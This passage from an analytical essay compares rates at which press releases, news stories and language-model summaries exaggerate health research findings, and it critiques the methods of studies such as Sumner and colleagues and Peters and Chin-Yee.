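The rates themselves are harder to compare. The software ignored a change from "is linked to" to "may increase", which the seven-level scale counts as exaggeration. Yu and colleagues report that when other researchers recounted the 2011 data without such changes, the hand-coded rates fell from 33% to 19% for universities and from 21% to 13% for journals. The automated rates are higher than these, even though the automated rule was meant to be stricter. This is probably because Yu and colleagues excluded from their count papers that already used causal language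 in their conclusions, which a release has little room to exaggerate. They also compared each release only with the abstract's conclusion, whereas the hand coders also searched the paper's discussion, where they could find a stronger statement.

The classifier tended to mistake background for findings, as in the sentence "choking is a leading cause of injury among children", which is causal but doesn't report a result from the study. The rule about headlines was partly meant to prevent this.

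### Claims that get weaker

Most of the figures so far count only claims that became stronger. In *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, Wright and Augenstein (2021) used the human coders' grades from the two university studies to assemble 663 pairs of abstracts and releases, so that they could test their software on examples of every kind. The release made a stronger main claim than the abstract in 144 pairs (22%), an equally strong one in 406 (61%) and a weaker one in 113 (17%).

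Press officers weakened claims nearly as often as they strengthened them. Some of the changes in both directions must be coding errors, since a mistake can raise a claim's grade as easily as lower it. A measure that counts only increases therefore counts some of those errors as exaggeration. On the harshest reading, the true excess of exaggeration over understatement is only about five percentage points.

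That reading is too harsh for observational studies. The two university samples contained only 336 releases about observational research, so the 663 pairs must include many trials and experiments. An abstract reporting a trial can properly say that a drug lowers blood pressure, which is at the top of the scale, so the release can only match or weaken the claim. When an abstract reports only an association, the release has room to make a stronger claim. Pooling the two kinds of study hides how far releases about observational research tend to strengthen the abstract's claims.

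Wührl and colleagues also found changes in both directions. Their annotators, who had degrees in the relevant fields, judged 42.5% of findings in news stories to be more general than in the paper and 28.5% to be less general. In tweets, 67.4% of findings were more general than in the paper, though tweets strengthened causal claims slightly less often than news did (12.4% against 14.2%). Across news and tweets together, the level of certainty changed in about 60% of findings. It rose in about 33%, so it must have fallen in about 27%.

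The choice of pairs affects all these rates. The researchers kept only pairs that earlier annotators had rated as reporting nearly the same information, which probably lowers the rates by excluding the loosest retellings. They then removed pairs with almost identical wording, which raises the rates by excluding faithful copies. When the team ran trained classifiers on 35,150 further pairs of findings from papers and news, the great majority of the news findings kept the paper's causal relation. The classifiers were only moderately accurate, but this result suggests that the typical finding in science news does not exaggerate the paper's causal claim.

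A measure that counts both exaggeration and understatement can be high even when writers have only a slight tendency to exaggerate. Certainty distortion is one such measure, and Belem and colleagues report a rate of 23.9% in human-written news.

### News that is less certain than the abstract

Some large studies find that reporters, on average, make findings sound less certain than the papers do. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) asked trained annotators to rate how certain scientific findings sounded on a six-point scale, then trained a language model to predict the ratings. They used ratings rather than just counting hedges because hedges explain only part of how certain a sentence sounds. A call for more studies to establish whether a link is causal, for example, may contain no hedge word from the standard list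 but still expresses plenty of doubt.

They then matched 6,586 pairs in which an abstract and an American news story about the paper reported the same finding. After allowing for the field, the journal's standing, sentence length and several other differences, they found that the news versions were less certain. Journalists often gave approximate numbers, using words like "roughly", where the abstract gave exact figures. They also expressed more doubt about how likely or how large an effect was. But they tended to drop phrases such as "we suspect", in which scientists express their own doubt.

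Matching errors are unlikely to explain this result, since 63 of the 70 pairs that the researchers checked described the same finding. However, the matching method may have favoured careful stories. Two sentences had to share at least three significant words, and the shared words had to make up more than 30% of all the different words in the two. The method would have missed a headline that turned the gardening abstract into "Gardening keeps pensioners on their feet", for example, because the two share only one significant word. Free paraphrases give a writer the most room to exaggerate, and the method would have excluded many of them.

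Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022) dealt with much of this problem in *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*. They trained a model on people's judgements of whether two sentences reported the same finding, so that it could match sentences with few words in common. It found 1.1 million matching pairs between 26,784 news stories and the full text of 12,147 papers. The news again played down both certainty and the strength of causal claims compared with abstracts, but it overstated both compared with the papers' sections on limitations.

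The second finding may have a simpler explanation than reporters ignoring limitations. Authors often state a result boldly in the abstract and cautiously among the limitations, so a reporter who copies the abstract exactly will seem to overstate the cautious version. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that scientists may write differently in different parts of a paper. Their study is also not an independent check on the earlier one, because it used the same certainty model and its team includes both of the earlier paper's authors.

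The same study found that press releases and specialist science outlets stayed closer to papers than general news did. Closeness here means reporting the same information, so a sentence can be less close because it leaves something out, without exaggerating. Still, the result fits the hand-coded studies, in which some stories exaggerated when the release had not.

A news story or press release can sound less certain than the paper and still exaggerate causation, as the gardening press release did. Pei and Jurgens also compared averages rather than rates, and an average can fall while a large minority of stories become more certain. They studied findings of every kind, whereas the causal rates come only from observational research, where overstating cause is easiest.

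These results show that news does not strengthen scientific claims in every respect. A language model trained on news would be exposed to a great deal of added doubt as well as added causal claims. If models consistently present findings as more certain, imitating the average reporter would not explain it.

### The human rates side by side

The first table gives the hand-coded rates and the number of releases or stories each rate is based on. The news rates account for cases where several stories come from one release.

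| Writer and measure | Sumner and colleagues: universities, 2011 | Sumner and colleagues: journals, 2011 | Bratton and colleagues: universities, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press releases: stronger advice | 40% of 213 | 23% of 247 | 51% of 74 |
| Press releases: stronger causal claim | 33% of 182 | 21% of 164 | 27% of 154 |
| Press releases: non-human results applied to people | 36% of 105 | 11% of 112 | 21% of 117 |
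| News: stronger advice | 36% of 360 | 27% of 411 | 55% of 248 |
| News: stronger causal claim | 39% of 261 | 38% of 237 | 49% of 237 |
| News: non-human results applied to people | 47% of 115 | Too few cases | 33% of 129 |

The second table covers the larger automated counts and the studies of paired findings, which used other definitions of exaggeration.

| Writer | Measure | Rate | Denominator | Source |
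|---|---|---|---|---|
| University press releases | Correlational conclusion became a direct causal claim | 25.3% | 3,021 releases | Yu and colleagues |
| Journal press releases | Correlational conclusion became a direct causal claim | 16.7% | 1,534 releases | Yu and colleagues |
| All press releases, including other institutions | Correlational conclusion became a direct causal claim | 22% | 6,244 releases | Yu and colleagues |
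| University press releases | Main claim stronger than in the abstract | 22% (weaker in 17%) | 663 pairs | Wright and Augenstein |
| News | Correlation, or no relation, became causation | 14.2% | About 500 pairs | Wührl and colleagues |
| News | More certain than the paper | 33.0% | About 500 pairs | Wührl and colleagues |
| News | More general than the paper | 42.5% (less general in 28.5%) | About 500 pairs | Wührl and colleagues |
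| News | Average certainty compared with the abstract | Lower in news | 6,586 pairs | Pei and Jurgens |

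## Missing caveats, and whether press offices can change

Press releases also mislead by leaving out a study's limitations. For *Press releases* (2002), Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz of Dartmouth Medical School read 127 releases from seven medical journals, including *The BMJ*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*. Only 29 (23%) mentioned any limitation of the study. Dartmouth Medical School's own press release about this research, *Medical Press Releases May Exaggerate Results and Fail To Include Study Limitations* (2002), also mentions no limitations. It reports that the journals had guidelines on matters such as length but no standards for reporting limitations.

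Not all of the other 77% were at fault, since a release about a large randomized trial may have no serious weakness to report. Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues (2009), in *Press Releases by Academic Medical Centers*, therefore looked separately at studies with obvious weaknesses. They read 200 releases that 20 American medical centres issued in 2005. Of the 113 about research on people, 40% described studies that were very small, had no comparison group, were still unpublished, or measured a stand-in for illness rather than illness itself. Of these releases, 58% lacked the relevant caution. One called a treatment "a safe and effective way to treat early stage lung cancer" after a study of 70 patients with no comparison group. LLaMA's summary of the dulaglutide trial used almost the same words.

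Some caveats were rarer still. Of 53 releases about observational studies with a comparison group, six warned that some other difference between the groups might explain the result. Another 64 releases claimed that animal or laboratory research mattered for human health, and six of those warned that the results might not apply to people.

Sumner and colleagues found similarly low rates of caveats in 2016, when they pooled their university and journal releases from 2011. Caveats about cause appeared in 14% of the 428 relevant releases, and caveats about advice in 15% of the 188 relevant ones. Caveats were not associated with exaggeration. Press officers didn't systematically add them to balance strong claims, and those who added them were not generally more careful. Counting caveats is therefore no substitute for counting exaggerated claims, whether people or models wrote the text.

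### From the paper to the headline

In *Influence of medical journal press releases on the quality of associated newspaper coverage*, Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2012) tracked newspaper coverage of 100 papers from five medical journals. Limitations appeared in 71% of the abstracts (counting editors' notes), 40% of the press releases and 29% of the news stories. In *The association between quality measures of medical university press releases...*, Winters, Larsson and colleagues (2019) found limitations less often in releases from medical universities in five countries.

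| Writers | Year of releases | What the release mentioned | Share of releases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven medical journals | About 2000 | Any limitation | 23% of 127 | *Press releases* |
| 20 US medical centres | 2005 | The relevant weakness, in clearly limited studies of people | 42% | Woloshin and colleagues |
| Four medical journals | 2008–09 | Any limitation | 40% of 68 | Schwartz and colleagues |
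| UK universities and leading journals | 2011 | A caveat about a causal or correlational claim | 14% of 428 | Sumner and colleagues |
| Universities in five countries | 2015 | The most important limitations | 21% of 170 | Winters and colleagues |

Three of these teams also compared news stories by whether the release had mentioned limitations or caveats, and they found similar rates. Stories mentioned them 46–48% of the time when the release did and 10–16% of the time when it did not. Schwartz and colleagues also looked at papers for which the journal had issued no release. Stories about those papers mentioned limitations 21% of the time, so reporters usually leave limitations out even without a journal release.

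The same team found good evidence that reporters copy from releases. Of 240 stories that put numbers on a result, 26% used a number that was in the release but not the abstract, while only 7% used one in the abstract but not the release. A shared number is better evidence of copying than a shared omission, because two people can independently decide to drop a caveat but are unlikely to arrive at the same number that way.

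Headlines often don't say that a study was done in animals. Triunfol and Gouveia (2021), in *What's not in the news headlines or titles of Alzheimer disease articles?*, collected 1,535 headlines about Alzheimer's research in mice, and 69.5% didn't mention mice or animals. The sample included 440 exact copies of the papers' titles, nearly all from one website that lists new research. Without those copies, the share rises to about 83%.

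Triunfol and Gouveia argue that scientists set the example, since 35% of the papers left mice out of their titles. Headlines mentioned mice 46% of the time when the paper's title did and 10% when it did not. But most of that gap also comes from headlines that copied the paper's title; among the other headlines, the rates were 20% and 14%.

### Does exaggeration win coverage?

The usual explanation for exaggeration is that reporters want bold claims and press officers supply them. Press officers do have a motive, since all 20 medical centres told Woloshin and colleagues that media coverage was an important measure of success, and 12 reported their number of media mentions to administrators. But if exaggeration works, exaggerated releases should get more coverage than faithful ones, and releases with caveats should get less than those without. Sumner and colleagues tested both predictions,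 counting a release as covered if it led to at least one news story.

| Releases from 2011 | Feature | Covered with it | Covered without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Exaggerated causal claim | 57% | 50% |
| Universities | Exaggerated advice | 59% | 52% |
| Universities | Animal results applied to people | 50% | 43% |
| Journals | Exaggerated causal claim | 66% | 49% |
| Journals | Exaggerated advice | 34% | 53% |
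| Both | Caveat about cause | 63% | 47% |
| Both | Caveat about advice | 48% | 56% |

Sumner and colleagues found no significant difference in news coverage between exaggerated and faithful university releases, but that does not rule one out. Exaggerated releases were covered more often by seven percentage points in all three comparisons, and for causal claims the confidence interval runs from 9 points less to 22 points more. Journal releases with exaggerated causal claims also received more coverage. In the two samples combined, 60% of 95 exaggerated releases and 49% of 251 faithful ones were covered, which is still not a statistically significant difference. Journal releases with exaggerated advice received less coverage, but advice is the least reliable of the study's measures.

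About half of the press releases with faithful causal claims got news coverage, so press officers don't need to exaggerate to get it. Exaggeration may still help a little.

Press releases with caveats about cause were, if anything, more likely to get news coverage. In the university sample alone, 69% of releases with a caveat got coverage, compared with 51% of those without, though few releases had one. This does not show that caveats attract reporters. Sumner and colleagues suggest that press officers may have added them only when they already expected strong interest.

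The same problem affects every row of the table, because the releases being compared describe different papers. Suppose reporters cover 60% of exciting papers and 40% of dull ones when the releases are faithful, and exaggeration raises coverage by ten percentage points. If press officers exaggerate all the dull papers and none of the exciting ones, reporters will cover 50% of the exaggerated releases and 60% of the faithful ones, so exaggeration will appear to reduce coverage even though it increased it.

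The mouse study gives some evidence that omitting the species from a paper's title attracts more attention. Papers that left mice out of their titles were not significantly more likely to be in the news, but those that were covered averaged 3.9 stories each, compared with 3.0 for papers that named the animal. Papers that omitted mice also got about twice as many tweets. Excluding the copied titles widens the gap in stories to roughly 3.0 against 2.0. This comparison, too, is between different papers, and those with broader findings may both omit the species and interest more reporters. One of the study's two authors works for Humane Society International, an animal-protection group, which is a reason to want a replication.

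Press officers may also exaggerate without meaning to. Sumner and colleagues point out that making sentences shorter, simpler and more direct can strengthen a claim. A press officer who changes "was associated with a lower rate of" to "cuts" may only be trying to write well.

### Making authors answer for their releases

All 20 of the American medical centres asked investigators to approve releases about their work, and only two routinely used an independent reviewer. Approval didn't prevent exaggeration, and some of it came from the investigators themselves. Coders judged that about a quarter of the investigators' quotations overstated the importance of the findings.

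McCartney (2014), in *BMJ column; Research press releases need better policing*, proposed guidelines on what a release should include, such as the study's limitations and any conflicts of interest. The guidelines would be modelled on CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomized trials. In a letter responding to the column, Goldacre (2014), a doctor who writes about bad science, went further, arguing that journals should publish each release alongside its paper and name authors who take full responsibility for the release, including at least one of the paper's authors. StatsChat's *How to fix academic press releases* (2014) welcomed this as easy to do but noted that universities issue misleading releases too.

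That December, Goldacre extended the proposal to universities in *Preventing bad reporting on health research*, an editorial accompanying the first study by Sumner and colleagues. Every academic press release would name the press officers and scientists responsible and be linked to the paper, where other researchers could criticize the release.

The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the idea but doubted that it would be enough. In *Academics should be made accountable for exaggerations in press releases*, Gelman (2015) wrote that many academics would happily put their names to exaggerated claims. The lower rates in journal releases, where authors are usually less involved, support his view. Goldacre's proposal adds something to private approval, because colleagues would see the release and know whose it was, but how much that would restrain anyone is a guess. A reader responding to *Preventing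 bad reporting on health research* objected that exaggeration also comes from the way academia works, not only from individual misconduct.

Other proposals depend less on individual conscience. Woloshin and Schwartz suggested in 2002 that journals give press releases a standard format with a section for limitations, as many already do for abstracts. In 2009 they and their colleagues recommended that medical centres issue fewer releases about preliminary research, and accepted that this might reduce the centres' coverage.

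### A trial with nine press offices

Researchers have to change a press release's wording themselves to separate its effect from that of the underlying paper. Rachel Adams and colleagues, including Sumner, did this in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), working with nine British press offices at universities, journals and research funders. The offices sent the researchers draft releases about health research shortly before issuing them. The analysis covered 312 releases, nearly three-quarters of them about observational studies.

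The researchers randomly assigned each draft to one of four groups:

- **Matched claims.** They suggested wording to fit the evidence: "may" or "is linked to" for observational studies, and plain causal verbs for experiments.
- **Statement about cause.** They suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause, such as a warning that an observational study of wine drinkers could not show that wine caused their cancers.
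- **Both.** They made both kinds of suggestion.
- **Control.** They suggested only an irrelevant synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage".

Press offices could accept, edit or reject any suggestion. "May increase" counted as cautious in this trial, which did not use the seven-level scale.

Much of the intended change never happened. Of the 144 releases in the two groups due for matched claims, 55 already had claims that fitted the evidence and another 30 made no causal claim. The researchers suggested changes to the main claims of the other 59, and press offices accepted 35. They also accepted nine of 22 suggested changes to headlines. Main claims about observational studies ended up cautious in 91% of releases in the two matched-claim groups and 82% in the other two, which left little difference for reporters to respond to. The groups differed more in the statements about cause, which appeared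 in 40% of releases in the groups due for one and 17% in the others.

In one analysis, the researchers compared releases by the group they had been assigned to, which preserves the randomization. In the other, they compared releases by their final content, regardless of group.

| Outcome | By assigned group: intervention v no intervention | By final wording: with v without |
|---|---|---|
| News headline fits the evidence | 56% v 52% | 60% v 32% |
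| Main claim in the news fits the evidence | 62% v 60% | 67% v 39% |
| News story includes a statement about cause | 15% v 10% | 20% v under 1% |
| Release gets coverage: matched claims | 55% v 55% | Close to 60% in both |
| Release gets coverage: statement about cause | 53% v 56% | 66% v 52% |

In the randomized comparison, only the difference in headlines was statistically significant, and it is odd. News headlines fitted the evidence 52% of the time in the control group, 49% in the group with matched claims alone, and 62% in the group that received both kinds of suggestion, so the whole gain came from that last group. Nine edited headlines seem too few to explain the gain, although the edits to main claims could also have influenced headline writers.

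The differences by final wording are much larger, but they have the same weakness as the earlier observational studies. Press officers who chose careful wording may have been publicizing different sorts of papers or dealing with different reporters. The result for statements about cause is the hardest to explain this way, because such statements almost never appeared in the news unless the release had one, and most reporters would have had little reason to write one unprompted.

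The trial is only partly reassuring about coverage. Matched claims made no difference to it. Releases in the groups due for a statement about cause got slightly less coverage, 53% against 56%, which could easily be chance. But the share of releases with a statement was only 23 percentage points higher in those groups, so if each statement had reduced a release's chance of coverage by ten points, the groups would have differed by only about two. The trial can't rule out a reduction of that size. When releases were compared by their final wording, however, those that had a statement got more coverage.

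Sumner and colleagues warned in 2016 that reporters might start to ignore caveats if they became common. In the trial, about half of the final releases on observational studies had explicit caveats about cause, and 20% of the stories about those releases repeated the caveat. In the 2011 sample, where caveats were rare, 46% of such stories did. The lower rate in the trial may be the effect they feared, but the 2011 coders also accepted vaguer caveats, such as a call for more research.

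The press offices' drafts for the trial were more cautious than their earlier releases, even before the researchers had suggested any changes to them. Among releases on observational studies, under 10% of a sample from the same offices in 2014 and 2015 had explicit caveats about cause, compared with over 30% of the trial drafts. Cautious headlines and main claims had also become more common. Press officers may have taken more care because they knew researchers would read their drafts. They may also have learned from earlier suggestions, since an office could receive advice on one release and then write another that was assigned to the control group. Or the offices that volunteered may already have been changing. Whatever the reason, press officers were able to write more cautiously in their ordinary work.

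### Before and after December 2014

Press offices outside the trial may have changed as well. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) compared releases from the first half of 2014 with releases from the first half of 2015. The first study by Sumner and colleagues had come out between the two periods, in December 2014, and attracted wide attention. The releases came from the same 20 universities and *The BMJ*, which had published the study. Bratton, Adams and colleagues counted a release as overstated if it made a plain causal claim, or said that one thing "can" cause another, when the research was observational and the paper had made no such claim. They removed references to dates so that the coders wouldn't know which year a text came from.

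The rate fell from 28% to 13%, but the sample was only 98 releases and the difference was only just statistically significant. If the releases were split about evenly between the two years, the fall amounts to roughly seven releases.

There was no comparison group of press offices that hadn't heard of the study, so other changes between the two years could explain the fall. A similar count for 2011 gives 19%. The publicity may have reversed a rise, or 2014 may have been unusually bad and 2015 closer to normal. Bratton and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2014 study, acknowledge both possibilities.

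Overstatement in the news fell from 30% to 20%, but the change was not significant. If reporters follow releases only part of the time, overstatement should fall less in the news than in releases. Across both years, reporters overstated cause in about 70% of stories when the release had done so and about 15% when it had not. At those rates, a fall from 28% to 13% in releases would reduce overstatement in the news from about 30% to 22%.

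Better press releases would not remove causal claims that come from the papers themselves. Bratton and colleagues started with 168 observational papers, an estimated 40% of which already made causal claims.

The human baseline therefore depends on who was writing and when, so a claim that models exaggerate more than people should specify both. A chatbot that turned correlation into cause in 20% of its summaries, counted by the same rule, would seem more careful than university press officers in early 2014, less careful than those a year later, and about the same as those in 2011. It would seem less careful than the journals' press officers of 2011, who overstated cause in 13% of releases by a similar count.

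## Model summaries compared with expert summaries of the same studies

The main evidence that models exaggerate more than people comes from Peters and Chin-Yee, who compared model summaries with those written by medical experts, not press officers or reporters. Of their 4,900 model summaries, 4,300 are of 200 abstracts, the 25 most recent from each of eight journals at the end of 2023. Four of the journals are medical (*The Lancet*, *The BMJ*, *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*), and the other four, including *Nature* and *Science*, cover a wider range of research. The remaining 600 summaries are of 100 full articles about clinical studies from the same medical journals. Experts had already summarized each of those articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*.

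Peters and Chin-Yee chose four models in early 2024 and tested six newer ones in March 2025. They used up to three prompts for the abstracts. One asked for a summary, one added "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", and one told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

Two coders then marked each text as generalized if it contained even one generic, present-tense conclusion or recommendation. A third coder, who didn't know which texts came from models, checked 100 of the texts and agreed well with the first two (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95).

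### Ten models on the same medical abstracts

All ten models summarized the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a generalized conclusion. The odds ratios below pool results across prompts and settings, and for the four older models they also include the other 100 abstracts. They therefore don't follow directly from the percentages.

| Model | Generalized summaries, plain prompt | Increase over the abstracts, all prompts tried (percentage points) | Odds ratio against the abstracts |
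|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | −1 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 4 to 19 | 1.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 14 to 26 | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | 20 | 2.3 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | 21 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 26 to 67 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 30 to 36 | 2.6 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | 31 | 2.6 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 45 to 60 | 9.0 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 56 to 73 | 39 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that six of the ten models generalized significantly more than the abstracts did, but only five met their own threshold for significance. They required a p-value below 0.025 because they ran several analyses, and the p-value for ChatGPT-4.5 was 0.047.

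Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalized in 40 summaries, almost as many as ChatGPT-4.5, which generalized in 41 and is among the six models that did differ significantly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was also double that of the abstracts, and with only 100 summaries, a non-significant difference is weak evidence of faithfulness. The evidence for Claude 2 is stronger, because across all 200 abstracts it broadened 10 and narrowed 13.

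For LLaMA 3.3 70B, Peters and Chin-Yee give an increase of 69–73% in their text, which leaves out the 56% for the step-by-step prompt. But their percentages understate how often the model broadened findings when it could, because they are shares of all 100 abstracts, including 20 that were already generalized and couldn't be broadened. With the prompt that asked for accuracy, the model broadened 73 of the other 80, or 91%. The paper also describes an odds ratio of 39 as "39 times", which exaggerates the increase, since a rise from 20% to 89% is about four and a half times.

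The models also look less one-sided when changes are counted as a share of the abstracts that could have changed in each direction. With the plain prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14 of the 80 abstracts it could have broadened (18%) and narrowed three of the 20 it could have narrowed (15%), so its two rates were close. LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened 89% of those it could have broadened and narrowed 10% of those it could have narrowed, so it still clearly tended to broaden.

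The claim that newer models do worse fits the LLaMA and Claude families better than OpenAI's. With the plain prompt, the rate rose from 51% to 89% between the two LLaMA models and from 19% to 31% to 40% across the three Claude models. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 50% for GPT-4 Turbo to 65% for ChatGPT-4o, then fell to 41% for ChatGPT-4.5.

### Mostly a measure of tense

In practice, the score depends almost entirely on tense. Peters and Chin-Yee define generics as present-tense statements, and recommendations are usually in the present tense too, so a text with any generalized conclusion nearly always has one in the present tense. In their breakdown for the four older models, the number of abstracts broadened equals the number in which the model changed a past-tense result to the present, for every model and prompt. GPT-4 Turbo with the plain prompt, for example, broadened 41 of the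 200 abstracts and changed the tense in 41. It introduced generics in 51, but at least ten of those abstracts already had a present-tense conclusion, so their score stayed the same.

Changes of very different importance therefore get the same score. One abstract reported that among adults with obesity, bariatric surgery "was associated with" less obesity-related cancer than no surgery. DeepSeek changed "was" to "is" and kept both the comparison and the population, so the claim stayed at level 3 on the causal scale. Another abstract reported that among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk", which raised the claim from level 3 to level 7. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't count how many summaries turned correlation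 into cause, so their results can't be compared with the 33% for university press releases or the 21% for journals.

Hedging doesn't affect the score either. The coders counted LLaMA's sentence "the study suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" as generalized, because the claim after "suggests" is a generic. Peters and Chin-Yee argue that hedged generics are still a problem, since the study's researchers may have avoided them because they lacked the evidence.

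Most people seem to regard a sentence like "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" as properly cautious. In their study of generics, Peters and colleagues asked people to imagine a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect and choose the best way to report it. Of those who chose, 64% preferred that sentence, with similar shares among experts and laypeople. Only 16% preferred the past tense, and 6% preferred the bare generic "XYZ is an effective treatment". So a model that rewrote a past-tense abstract in the most popular form would score as overgeneralizing. However, the participants were reporting a finding from scratch, and might have been stricter about a summary of someone else's cautious sentence.

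In the same study, participants rated how widely 18 real conclusions from psychology and medicine applied, using a five-point scale. Each conclusion was worded as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge. Participants rated past-tense versions 0.36 points below generics on average. The gap was 0.49 points larger for psychologists than for laypeople, who rated past-tense claims only somewhat below generics. Tense therefore matters most to the readers who are least likely to be misled. The result for laypeople partly agrees with Clelland and Haigh, who found no significant effect of tense among laypeople.

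ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, the two models in the study, rated generics 0.25 and 0.53 points more widely applicable than laypeople did, and 1.05 and 0.69 points more credible. Peters and colleagues suggest that models may fill their summaries with generics because they rate them so highly. This is open to doubt because DeepSeek, despite its high ratings, chose the bare generic as the best wording only 2 times out of 50, close to the human rate, while ChatGPT-5 chose it 26 times. Yet an earlier DeepSeek model had broadened the claims in up to 67 of the 100 medical abstracts. The versions differ, but a model's choice between ready-made sentences may be a poor predictor of what it writes.

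### Medical authors and other scientists

The choice of source texts matters as much as the choice of measure. Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 had generalized conclusions. Since only 20 of those were medical, the other 88 came from the 100 abstracts in the general journals. Only the four older models summarized both kinds. With the plain prompt, the number of generalized texts in each group of 100 was:

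| Text | General journals | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 88 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 88 | 34 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91 | 50 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 83 | 51 |
| Claude 2 | 86 | 19 |

Nearly all the broadening happened in medicine. The models had little room to broaden the general abstracts, and LLaMA 2 made slightly fewer generalized claims than their authors had. Peters and Chin-Yee note that top medical journals commonly prefer the past tense for results. Much of the broadening they detected may therefore be models switching from the past tense to the present, which is normal elsewhere in science.

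Whether models generalize more than people depends on which people they are compared with. Medical authors generalized in 20% of their abstracts, and nine of the ten models did so more often. Authors in the general journals generalized in 88% of theirs, a rate that only LLaMA 3.3 70B reached when it summarized medical research with the plain prompt.

The models' overgeneralizing is still a fault, because a trial of one dose in one age group usually supports a narrower claim than a chemistry experiment does. The house style helps to mark that difference, and a summary should keep it. But the result gives no reason to think that models generalize more than scientists as a whole do.

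### The comparison with *Journal Watch*

The 100 full articles provide a better test because experts and models summarized the same clinical studies. The odds of a generalized conclusion did not differ significantly between the experts' summaries and the papers (odds ratio 1.35). In the models' summaries, those odds were 6.7 times as high as in the papers and 4.85 times as high as in the experts' summaries.

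Only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek took part, and the figure of 4.85 hides large differences between them:

| Model | Summaries | Odds ratio against *Journal Watch* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, programming interface | 100 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo in ChatGPT, three rounds | 300 | 3.5, 3.2 and 6.5 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 100 | 17 |
| DeepSeek | 100 | 29 |

The first of these misses the study's threshold for significance, which was stricter here (p = 0.017, against a threshold of 0.0125). GPT-4 Turbo, the oldest of the three models, wrote two-thirds of the summaries, so the average mostly describes a model that was already dated when the study appeared. The two newer models did much worse. Peters and Chin-Yee included no Claude or LLaMA model in this comparison, so it omits the models that exaggerated least in the abstract test and the one that exaggerated most.

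Unlike the models, the experts also knew whom they were writing for. Peters and Chin-Yee adapted the prompt to ask for a title, as *Journal Watch* provides, but did not tell the models to write as experts or for clinicians. They acknowledge that such instructions might change the rates. If *Journal Watch* shares the medical journals' preference for the past tense, the comparison also partly measures knowledge of that convention.

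Even so, the odds ratios for ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek are too large to dismiss. When simply asked to summarize a clinical paper, both drew present-tense conclusions far more often than experts who summarized the same paper. It is unknown whether they would also have done so more often than a university press office.

### Is faithfulness the right standard?

Grawitch accepts that models often loosen the wording of abstracts but objects to calling this a distortion of the evidence. The coding detects any departure from the text and cannot distinguish an unwarranted exaggeration from a reasonable inference. Grawitch would therefore read the study as a test of how closely models follow a text, which provides little evidence about whether they do anything worse than scientists do when interpreting their own results.

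Peters and Chin-Yee concede that broad claims can be justified and that readers want to know what a result means for them now. But they still defend the original text as the standard when a user asks only for a summary. The *Journal Watch* results are evidence against the idea that summarizing a study requires broadening its claims, because the experts summarized the studies without doing so, although they wrote for a specialized audience.

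Faithfulness seems the right standard when someone asks for a summary without further instructions. Grawitch's objection is stronger against how Peters and Chin-Yee measured faithfulness, because changing "was" to "is" doesn't necessarily make a summary unfaithful in a way readers would care about.

Grawitch also points out that Peters and Chin-Yee go beyond their own narrow comparisons when they discuss what the results imply. Their abstract does so too, concluding that the results "indicate a strong bias in many widely used LLMs". Because that conclusion is in the present tense, the abstract counts as generalized under their own rule. This weakens Grawitch's informal retest, in which two newer chatbots summarized Peters and Chin-Yee's article, because a summary can't count as broadening an abstract that is already generalized.

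Utrecht University's press release about the study claimed more than the paper did. It opens by saying that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but Peters and Chin-Yee counted broader conclusions and did not assess whether any were unwarranted or wrong. The 73% also comes from one model with one prompt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figure with the same prompt was 4%. The release then says chatbots are nearly five times as likely to generalize "as their human counterparts". It does not mention that the comparison included only three models, that the humans were experts writing for clinicians, or any of the study's limitations.

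Some of this began in the paper. Its abstract also uses the phrase "nearly five times more likely" without identifying the human writers, and its conclusion refers to "inaccuracies in generalization". The release quotes both Peters and Chin-Yee, and university press offices usually ask scientists to approve the text. One release can't show how common exaggeration is, but this one illustrates how experts on exaggeration can contribute to it.

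### A press office tries ChatGPT

The closest comparison with press officers is a test by the press team of *Science* and its sister journals, which sends reporters short summaries of forthcoming papers. *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* (Eisenstadt, 2025) describes the test and concludes that ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, did not meet the team's standards. Eisenstadt, who led the work, gave more detail in interviews with Grammar Girl (*What a 'Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI*) and The Last Word on Nothing (*Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases*).

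For about a year from December 2023, the writers nominated up to two papers a week that they had already covered, about 64 in all. ChatGPT summarized each paper using three prompts, one of which set out the team's own template. The writer who had covered the paper then compared ChatGPT's summaries with the original summary and scored them from one to five on how compelling they were and whether they could go out alongside the team's work. Eisenstadt told Grammar Girl that the average scores were all between two and three.

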